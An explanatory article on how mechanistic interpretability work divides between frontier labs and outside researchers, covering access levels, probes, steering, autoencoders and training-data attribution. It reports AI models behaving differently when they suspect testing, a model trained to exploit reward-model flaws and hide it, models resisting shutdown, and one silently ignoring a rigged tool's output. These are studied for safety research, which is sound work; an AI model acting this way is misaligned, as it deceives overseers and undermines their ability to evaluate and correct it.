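# Who does mechanistic interpretability: the division of work between frontier AI labs and outside researchers

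## What interpretability needs from a model, and who has it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains how a neural network produces its behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Developers of a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, design the training process but do not write the procedures the trained model uses to answer questions. Training encodes those procedures in billions of numbers, which researchers need in order to work out the procedures. A few companies keep the numbers for the strongest models private. Most universities, nonprofits and startups therefore study weaker models that anyone can download, and researchers disagree about whether this division of labour is sensible or a problem to fix.

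The best source for the field's own account of itself is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Five of its 29 authors gave Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation; the others came from universities, nonprofits and startups. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, or to reach some practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. To get there, researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The review says that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that several persuasive explanations later turned out to be false. Its authors also acknowledge that developers still mostly train, test and debug their systems without any understanding of the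 internals.

### A small example

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay fixed afterwards and determine how it transforms any input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand activations for every word or word-piece. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a pattern of activations that can be stronger or weaker.

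Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the basic experiment, called activation patching, with capital cities. A model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" and "the capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts and records the activations at one layer, $h_F$ for France and $h_I$ for Italy. The researcher then runs the French prompt again, replaces $h_F$ with $h_I$, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now answers "Rome", the information that separates Italy from France here passes through those activations. If it still answers "Paris", the information reaches the output another way. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both are completed by a city, so the experiment doesn't show how the model determines that the answer should be a city.

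Subtracting one record from the other gives a direction, $v = h_I - h_F$. For this one pair, adding $v$ to $h_F$ is the same as overwriting $h_F$ with $h_I$. But averaging $v$ over many pairs of sentences about the two countries removes some of what is specific to any one sentence. The researcher can then add $v$ while the model processes new text, such as "people in France speak", and see whether "Italian" replaces "French". Adding a direction to push behaviour one way is called steering. If the answer changes as predicted, that supports the claim that $v$ stands for "Italy rather than France".

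The experiment needs someone to read activations and also to change them. Reading alone would have given only a correlation.

### Which methods need which access

Several other tools build on the same two operations.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a property of the input or the answer, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes to form hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

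A gradient is the rate at which some quantity, say the model's score $m$ for the answer "Rome", changes when a weight or an activation changes slightly. Gradients give a cheap substitute for patching. Testing a million components one by one takes a million runs of the model, whereas the approximation

$$\Delta m \approx \nabla_h m \cdot (h_I - h_F)$$

estimates every component's effect from a few runs. It is a straight-line estimate, and it goes wrong where the network's response bends.

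Probes require the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for concepts without that help, by learning to rewrite each activation list $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are the learned directions, and training pushes nearly all the strengths $f_i(h)$ to zero on any given input. The set of directions is the dictionary, and each direction is a feature, which ideally matches one concept. The dictionary has to be large because models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Rewriting the activations this way loses information, sometimes a lot. According to the review, when researchers replaced GPT-4's original activations with versions rewritten using a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as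 a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what a layer does to its input rather than to rebuild the activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later layer. Circuit tracing uses these features as the nodes of a map and estimates how strongly each one influences the others and the final answer on a given prompt. Researchers then check the map by switching features off or on inside the model.

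Writers on AI auditing sort access into levels. In the scheme of Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the probabilities of output words. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, code and documentation. Matching these levels to the methods gives roughly this:

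| Method | What the researcher reads or changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting; reading the model's written reasoning | Output text | Black-box |
| Deleting parts of a prompt and measuring the shift in the answer's probability | Output probabilities | Grey-box |
| Training a probe | Activations, read only | Grey-box, if it includes activations |
| Training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder | Activations over a very large body of text | As for probes; white-box to test the features |
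| Activation patching and steering | Activations, read and changed | White-box |
| Gradient approximations to patching | Activations and gradients | White-box |
| Circuit tracing | Activations, gradients and weights, plus a trained dictionary | White-box |
| Explaining how training produced a mechanism | Training data and copies saved during training | White-box and outside-the-box |

The line between grey-box and white-box access is unclear. Casper and colleagues say grey-box access does not allow mechanistic interpretability, though their own definition of grey-box can include activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a more helpful scheme, in which grey-box users may observe activations but only white-box users may change them. Under that scheme, a grey-box researcher could train a probe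 on a closed model but could not run the second half of the capital-cities experiment.

No row in the table requires the researcher to have a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on a model that stays on the developer's servers. In their comparison, this permits every technique that full white-box access does except copying the parameters. *Structured access* (2022) had already suggested that researchers could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run and get back only the results, or that approved researchers could have a deeper interface than ordinary customers.

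Companies do not sell this kind of access. Commercial interfaces offer at most the probabilities of a few likely output words, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity*, and those for the Claude and GPT-5 families do not offer even that. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) know of no closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) whose provider exposes its internal states. They conclude that closed models cannot support mechanistic work at all and that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, "sometimes" can. The "sometimes" matters for the last row of the table, because many developers of open-weight models withhold the training data, and without it a researcher can find a mechanism but may not be able to say where it came from. Pythia, OLMo and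 SmolLM are among the few model families released with their data, training code and copies saved partway through training.

### Who holds what

Frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable models, have everything in the table, but only for their own models. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic, for example, can examine Claude's internals but has only an outsider's access to Gemini. Labs also have the computing power to train large dictionaries and engineers to build tools around one family of models, and they can start work on a model before its release. They are weaker on publication. Sharkey and colleagues, some of them lab employees, credit industry with significantly advancing the field but also observe that corporations "publish selectively" and often have financial conflicts of interest.

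University groups can publish what they like, and a downloaded model stays the same for as long as they want to study it, while a commercial model can change or disappear in the middle of a project. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argued that academics can have the expertise and independence to scrutinise the largest models. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), they lack transparent access to models and enough computing power. That paper describes a service that partly solves the computing problem by letting many researchers share one running copy of a large open model and read and change its activations remotely. Limited access also affects which questions researchers study. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* and found that some had dropped research agendas, including work on behaviour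 that only the most capable systems show, because they could not get suitable models.

Nonprofits and startups are harder to generalise about. The affiliations on the 2025 review include EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and releases open models; FAR AI, a nonprofit safety research group; and Goodfire, an interpretability startup. None has its own closed frontier model. A nonprofit can usually publish as freely as a university but depends on grants. A startup may have more money for computing and more reason to keep its best tools private.

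Some outside organisations get closer to closed models, on terms the developers set. The evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test frontier models under agreements with the labs. They often have little time. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, Charnock and colleagues report, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run existing tests but very little for interpretability, where a tool built for one model may need rebuilding for the next. Most of the access is also the wrong kind for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access for outsiders as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Evaluators may not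 be entirely free to discuss their access either. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, someone from METR said that whether it could publicly discuss its access to a released model would depend on its agreement with the lab.

That post is mainly about a different shortage. Its author worries that outsiders will lose the use of the best models as research assistants. One commenter replied that studying a model requires other things, including interfaces to its internals. A university with generous access to the latest Claude could get a lot of help with its code but still be unable to patch any of Claude's activations.

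### Three positions

People who think about this division of labour tend towards one of three views, which can overlap:

- Interpretability of the most capable models should happen mainly inside the labs, because only they have the weights, the computing power and the tools together.
- Outside researchers should build the science on open models, because anyone can repeat and challenge the results.
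- Developers should let outside researchers examine the internals of closed models under controlled conditions, because neither a company's account of its own model nor a study of a different model is an adequate check.

Much of the disagreement is about values, in particular how far to trust companies and how much risk of leaked weights or trade secrets is tolerable. A good deal of it turns on facts, however:

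- How far do the models that outsiders study lag behind the ones in use? A small gap would weaken both the first view and the third.
- Do findings on an open model hold for a closed one? Sharkey and colleagues list the transfer of conclusions between model families as an open question, and the second view depends heavily on the answer.
- What do dictionaries and circuit tracing cost on a large model? If only a lab can pay, opening the model's internals to a university will not achieve much by itself.
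- Can published dictionaries, free software and shared computing make up for the infrastructure inside a lab?
- How much internal access does an outside auditor need to reach conclusions that black-box testing cannot, and who is able to check the interpretability evidence that developers present about their own models?
- Can startups and nonprofits carry methods and findings between the labs and the universities, or do they end up with the constraints of both?
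- Do the labs' grants and mentoring influence what outsiders choose to study? If they do, outside research is less independent than it looks.

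## The case for doing frontier interpretability inside the labs

Before a model's release, a lab's own researchers have access to its training data and saved copies, so they can trace a strange behaviour to its source and tell the people who can remove the faulty data or delay the release. An outsider who makes the same discovery a year later on a different model may learn something about neural networks in general. But by then the company has released its model, and the discovery may not apply to it.

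### How one lab team chooses its problems

The fullest account of how a lab team uses this position is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team posted in December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly by making them rebuild activations more accurately, and felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. It has since given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now works on problems it thinks someone must solve to get a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

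In the conference talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes choosing projects through a series of filters. The team lists everything that might help and keeps what seems essential. It then narrows the list to problems where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage, and finally to those it can test on today's models.

In economics, a person's comparative advantage is the work they can do while giving up the least elsewhere. The post uses the term more loosely, to mean what people with interpretability training can add that most machine-learning researchers would struggle to. Its list includes changing a model's internals, explaining in depth why a model did something, testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer, and finding things nobody thought to look for. University researchers can have these skills too. Google DeepMind says it mostly left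 its other advantages (frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power) out of the advice, but it does weigh them when choosing its own projects, and looks for work it can do better than outsiders. The comparative-advantage argument for in-house work is that if only lab staff can work on certain problems, they should take those and leave the rest to others.

Each project has a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task", an experiment on a current model whose success would be evidence of progress. Researchers may also explore without a proxy task, but the team aims to see signs of progress within about two weeks. Researchers should usually drop an exploration that doesn't lead to a testable prediction.

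The post's advice is the same for people in industry and academia. They should name a North Star and a proxy task before starting, and spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate. Work on toy models or very small ones such as GPT-2 Small needs a stronger justification, because the results may not carry over to frontier models. According to the post, simple methods suit outsiders especially well because these methods need less computing power.

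Researchers inside the labs still get better material to study. Google DeepMind credits part of the success of Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic to being among the first to study the internals of new frontier models, and to having private data such as transcripts from reinforcement learning (training by reward). With so much new material, the team can explore without a fixed goal for longer, and Google DeepMind doubts that many readers of its post can do the same. Oddly, this means the researchers with the best reason for open-ended exploration work at a company, while academics are supposed to limit their time on it.

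### Would this crowd out discovery?

The main objection in the comments on the forum LessWrong came from someone called Richard in the thread, almost certainly Richard Ngo, since he mentions his own research on "coalitional agency". Ngo argued that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years itself steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially before they had developed them. He worried that mechanistic interpretability would turn from science into engineering, though he later named it as one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him.

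Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that incremental work produces the vast majority of the world's progress, so anyone who believes it can substantially reduce the risk should lean towards such work. Ngo doubts that incremental work reliably reduces the risk. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about intelligence also helped create the dangerous systems. The post concedes that undirected exploration may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and says the team disagrees about how much of it to do. It argues only that the field already has more curiosity-driven work than it should, because researchers enjoy it.

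David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, answered the post in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compared pragmatic researchers to the Venetian glassmakers who made spectacles, and curious ones to Galileo, who ground lenses from the same glass and pointed them at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo was already working on the great questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revision brings his position closer to Google DeepMind's advice to explore where researchers are likely to find something interesting.

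Both sides argue from examples picked with hindsight, so I don't think the exchange settles much about how to do science. It also bears more on what researchers study than on where they work, since a lab could give its staff years of free exploration and a university could set two-week deadlines. Bau's story doesn't fully carry over to the question of where the work happens, because Galileo could get the glass, while a professor today cannot get Claude's activations.

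### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's motivating example came from a competitor, Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in "honeypots", simulated scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing report released with the model, Claude took no misaligned action on any of 100 honeypot prompts, but in over 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Its perfect score might therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

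Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a copy of the model saved partway through the later stages of training, then compared an early copy with the finished model. Features for fake or fictional content had become much more active on the test scenarios. The researchers then steered the model, at every position in the text, against each of 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten of the directions were features, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one saying the assistant is being tested and one saying it is talking with a user.

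Steering along every direction reduced the remarks about testing. Some directions also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most, though for most directions the rate stayed at zero or was between 1% and 5%. Steering against ten random features of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without steering.

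According to Google DeepMind's summary, the ability to evaluate a frontier model broke and interpretability researchers fixed it, but the system card supports a narrower claim. Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Anthropic tuned the steering strength by hand and could not rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Hua argued that a lab should not train on synthetic honeypots if it also evaluates with them. He reports that Anthropic had stopped training on them by Claude Opus 4.5, and that steering that model had little effect on its misbehaviour.

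### Natural language autoencoders

A steering experiment needs someone to guess the relevant concept first. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that puts an activation into words without a guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation:

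$$h \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbalizer}}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat{h}, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ comes from. They first train on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that help the reconstructor get close to $h$. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the reconstructions score 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

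A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but that information could be in a code that only the two models share. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The texts still contain a lot of invented detail, and further training did not reduce it. The researchers advise readers to give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur across neighbouring words, because these are right more often than specifics or claims that appear only once.

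They used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found some.

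In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and circuit tracing supported this.

The method also picked up signs that the model was treating a prompt as a test without saying so. Anthropic's plain-language post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test about destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. These numbers are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample 50 points in each response and count the whole response if any one shows a sign. On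 a blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than the model's open remarks did.

The auditing game comes closest to a controlled trial. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The model developed habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An automated investigator, itself a Claude model, had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

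That is a large relative improvement, but the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. The setup was also favourable, because the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature. An autoencoder trained on a later layer picked up individual habits but not the motive, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Another Claude model graded the reports, using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted to match their own judgements of 22 reports. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the result cautiously.

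*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, argues that the method fails for both understanding and monitoring, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given claim and the verbalizer can make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit both problems. They use the texts to generate hypotheses and then test those another way, which seems reasonable to me and worked in the language-switching case. The tool's unreliability also strengthens the case for in-house work, because a less reliable tool needs more independent checking, and the decisive check here was a search of private training data.

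### What an outsider could not have done

Outsiders could have invented the method, and the paper credits one of them, Chalnev, with independently reaching a closely related design. Outsiders can also use the method, because Anthropic released its code and trained versions for several open models. The main training stage for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, which some universities could manage.

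No outsider could have built the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, since both halves start from copies of the model's weights. An outsider also couldn't have examined the early versions that switched languages, found the faulty examples, or compared the tests with private user conversations.

Steering Sonnet 4.5 required far less. Any customer could have noticed the model's remarks about being tested, and the prompt pairs take a minute to write. Google DeepMind says the best method in the Sonnet 4.5 work was a direction from a single pair of prompts, which takes almost no compute. Hua and his collaborators were already doing similar steering on models they had trained to behave differently under test, and Anthropic later used some of their prompts in its audit of Opus 4.5. But they lacked permission to read and change Claude's activations. So at least for this result, the lab's advantage came from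 its own decision about who gets access, which a developer could change. The company would still decide whether to retrain the model or delay its release.

### Where the argument is weak

Anthropic built Sonnet 4.5, designed the tests, chose the directions and the steering strength, and interpreted the results. In the same system card, it concludes that the model is "very likely" among the most trustworthy systems yet released. To its credit, Anthropic published a result that made its own tests look worse, and recommended that examining internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. But readers can't know whether other reasonable choices would have made the tests look even worse. In its post, Google DeepMind's team addresses the suspicion that it turned pragmatic to prove its worth to Google. The team responds that it has a lot of autonomy, which readers have to take on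 trust, and that people outside the labs had argued for the same approach, which anyone can check.

Labs also decide what outsiders get to see. Nanda's team read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some awareness of being tested and apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The public got a brief discussion in a safety report and a few excerpts. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their case studies to show what the method produces, so readers can't learn from them how often it misled an investigation.

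Outsiders may be unable to rerun even a published result. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but showed it a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even one. They say that this appears "non-replicable on the public API", the interface that customers use. Outsiders can test the released autoencoders on open models, which checks the method but not the claims about Claude.

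The labs cannot inspect one another's models either. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's occasional resistance to being shut down to confusion about which instruction took priority, and clarifying the prompt stopped it. Palisade, a research group outside the labs, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could only guess at the cause, because those models are closed to it too.

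## The case for open models and university research

The main reason to build interpretability research on open models is that anyone can download one, test a theory on it, and repeat other people's experiments on exactly the same weights. Palisade found resistance to shutdown in OpenAI's Codex models, which are not open-weight, so outside researchers could not study the behavior this way.

### What each level of openness supports

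Michaelov and colleagues make the most careful version of this argument, starting with the fact that commercial models change. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison.

Someone using ChatGPT or Claude is using more than a language model. The product may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so an outsider who sees correct arithmetic can't tell which part produced it.

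Finally, a text reply leaves out most of what the model computed. To test whether a model can distinguish possible events from impossible ones, a researcher might give it a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "leaves" and "water" as the filling. Neither word may be the model's top choice, so the researcher needs access to the probabilities of words she chooses. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired.

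How much this matters depends on the research question. The closed and open-weight columns below follow Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts. The last column extends their reasoning to fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

| Research question | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
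| Can any model do this at all? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How does this model behave? | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Which of two models does better, as models? | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the product around it | Yes | Yes |
| What explains the behaviour, judging by outputs? | Only if the provider also gives full output probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Which internal computations produce it? | No | Usually | Yes |
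| How did training produce those computations? | No | Rarely | Often, at a cost |

A model's final weights record only where training ended, and many different training histories could have produced the same mechanism. Checkpoints show when the mechanism formed, and the training data, in the order it was used, provides possible causes. With the training code as well, a researcher can remove a suspected cause and retrain the model, which is the most direct test.

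Much of this argument depends on what companies currently offer. If a provider promised to keep old versions running and let researchers read the internals, most of the "no" and "only if" entries would change. The argument also does not establish whether a finding from an open model holds for a closed one.

### Fully open models

Most downloadable models disclose much less about their training than fully open ones do. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases on whether their developers disclosed 24 kinds of information about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points and the 14 fully open ones 16.07. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because Islam and Zaman used access to data and code to sort the releases into groups. Even so, no open-weight developer met the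 standard for replicable data or for access to training code.

Openness doesn't reliably improve with time. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the openness score fell in 11 and rose in 6. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3. Even among the fully open developers, none documented the mix of languages in enough detail to earn the point for it.

Researchers who study training most often use two model families, Pythia and OLMo. According to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare models of different sizes without differences in data affecting the results. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and its second generation trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or word-pieces).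 More recently, the chip company AMD has released checkpoints from every major training stage of a model with 16 billion parameters, or weights, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has published all its training datasets, including the preference data it used after pretraining.

These releases let an academic publish what a lab employee usually can't. Readers of Anthropic's work on Claude's language-switching, for example, cannot search the training data or retrain the model without the faulty examples. Company approval can limit even work intended for the public. The code for *Physics of Language Models* (2026) first appeared through Meta's research arm, with training recipes and full results. But only 16 sets of weights were "cleared for release", and anyone who wants to examine the other 48 models must retrain them.

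### Tracing a mechanism to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) of Peking University show what a university group can do with a fully open model family. They studied induction heads. An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information from earlier words to the current one, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated patterns. If the text has contained "A B" and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely.

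The group wanted to know which training samples cause these heads to form. They scored each sample $z$ with an influence function, an estimate of what would happen if the model trained on that sample a little more:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

$L(z)$ is the model's prediction error on the sample $z$, and $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the right word on artificial repeated sequences. Both gradients cover only the head's weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the error as those weights change, and its inverse corrects for some directions being easier to move in than others. A positive score means more training on $z$ should strengthen the head.

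An induction head can form within about a thousand training steps, and the public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to follow that process. So Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models (14 million to 160 million parameters) using the published recipe and saved checkpoints much more often. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and picked the top 100,000.

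They then left out the high-scoring samples, and the heads formed later or more weakly. When they repeated those samples instead, the heads formed sooner. Removing or repeating random samples made almost no difference. Many of the influential samples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX and gibberish.

The influential samples mostly affected how fast the head formed. The models ended up with similar induction scores whether the group removed or repeated them, and the head still developed when the group ignored 95% of the samples during the key period.

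Chen and colleagues then asked another language model to extract patterns from the influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10–16% across the four sizes. Oddly, the 160-million-parameter model was helped more by patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model than by patterns found with the 160-million-parameter model itself (9.8% against 2.6%).

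The project took roughly 800 hours of A100 GPU time, or a little over four days on one machine with eight GPUs. Many universities can afford that. But the group retrained only models of up to 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it computed influence scores but did no retraining, so it has no comparable causal evidence at those sizes.

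Existing checkpoints are enough to answer some questions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the order in which parts of a larger mechanism appear in OLMo-2. Both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested. Somewhere between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, the smaller model learned to hold back when no label recurred. Finding a label by the item's category came last, by 630 billion tokens in the larger model and never in the smaller one. Even fully open models can be too weak to have the mechanism a researcher wants to study. The same study tested Pythia-1.4B, which performed at chance at every checkpoint and so provided no evidence about the order.

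### What universities are good at

People who favour university research usually say that academics can stay with a question for longer. Bau supports this with a line of work from his lab that began in 2022 with where GPT models store facts, moved on to how models represent functions, and by 2025 covered meanings that don't depend on any one language. But Anthropic has also studied the internals of language models since 2021. The difference is more about job security, because a professor with tenure can keep working on a subject after it becomes unfashionable, while a company can redirect a team. Google DeepMind's team redirected itself. Critics of academia point out that students and junior staff need publications, which rewards problems they can finish quickly.

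Interpretability research has links with other sciences, but it is harder to credit these to universities. Bau connects his lab's work to philosophy, including Wittgenstein's questions about language and meaning. In the best-known practical examples, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, and found features in Evo 2, a model of genomes. Companies were heavily involved in that kind of work. Tom McGrath, for instance, worked on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind before co-founding Goodfire, which now works with biomedical organisations.

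Companies can publish negative results too, as Google DeepMind did when it reported that its work on sparse autoencoders had been disappointing. But the company could have chosen not to publish, and outsiders don't know what other disappointing results stayed private. Chen and colleagues didn't need a company's permission to report that their influential samples were not essential.

Having many independent groups may be the biggest advantage. In 2022 Anthropic researchers proposed that induction heads underlie in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. Their evidence was largely observational. Crosbie and Shutova later disabled the heads in trained models and found that the models became worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead, and found that in-context learning increased and decreased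 along with the heads. They acknowledge that a hidden factor could be affecting both the heads and in-context learning, but the methods can go wrong in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence for the proposal. That evidence would be stronger if so many groups didn't use the same few models, since a quirk of one, such as Pythia, can skew all of their results.

### A political argument against closed AI

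Bau's group has also made this case to government. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues argue that the United States will lose its lead in AI if its companies keep their models closed. They compare those companies to AOL, which controlled many Americans' access to the internet in the 1990s and lost out to firms that made the open web usable. In their view, whoever understands AI models will dominate the industry, much as biochemistry gave drug companies an advantage over trial and error.

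The AOL comparison isn't very convincing, because Google built its business on an open web but kept its ranking system secret. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, provide better evidence. OpenAI released them first, yet interpretability researchers mostly studied DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because they could get its weights. This shows that access affects where research happens, but not that the country hosting the research wins commercially.

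Bau and colleagues ask for federal money for the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared service for running experiments on large models, as well as technical standards and dedicated computing. Bau directs that service, so he has an interest in whether it is funded. But he does not want every company to publish its weights. Bau (2024) wrote in *the right kind of openness for ai* that neither open nor closed models alone offer a credible way to reduce our ignorance about AI.

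He has a good reason to stop short of full openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can never recall weights that people have downloaded. That permanence lets scientists return to the same model for years, but it also means that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one. Anyone with the weights can also train away the safeguards. Z.AI, one of the organisations behind the framework, releases open-weight models itself.

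### Where the progress came from

Sceptics reply that universities had little to do with the field's main advances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells the field's history in *The Urgency of Interpretability* largely through the work of Chris Olah, who studied interpretability at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. He writes that Anthropic's researchers worked out basic mathematics for studying language models in 2021, then used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and later traced circuits.

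Amodei says that what he saw at those three companies influences his view. The labs probably did produce most of the field's best-known results, but his own account also includes work by others. He credits Arora and colleagues with describing in 2016 the basic idea of superposition, that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. He also says that Anthropic discovered the use of sparse autoencoders in parallel with others. These included a team led by Huben and Cunningham, who worked outside the frontier labs.

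Academia may have made its own position worse. Amodei mentions second-hand reports that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for reasons that looked like a pretext. But ICML accepted Chen and colleagues' paper in 2026, so any resistance is far from total. Amodei thinks the subject is "a natural fit for academic and independent researchers" because much of it is basic science that doesn't need enormous computing power.

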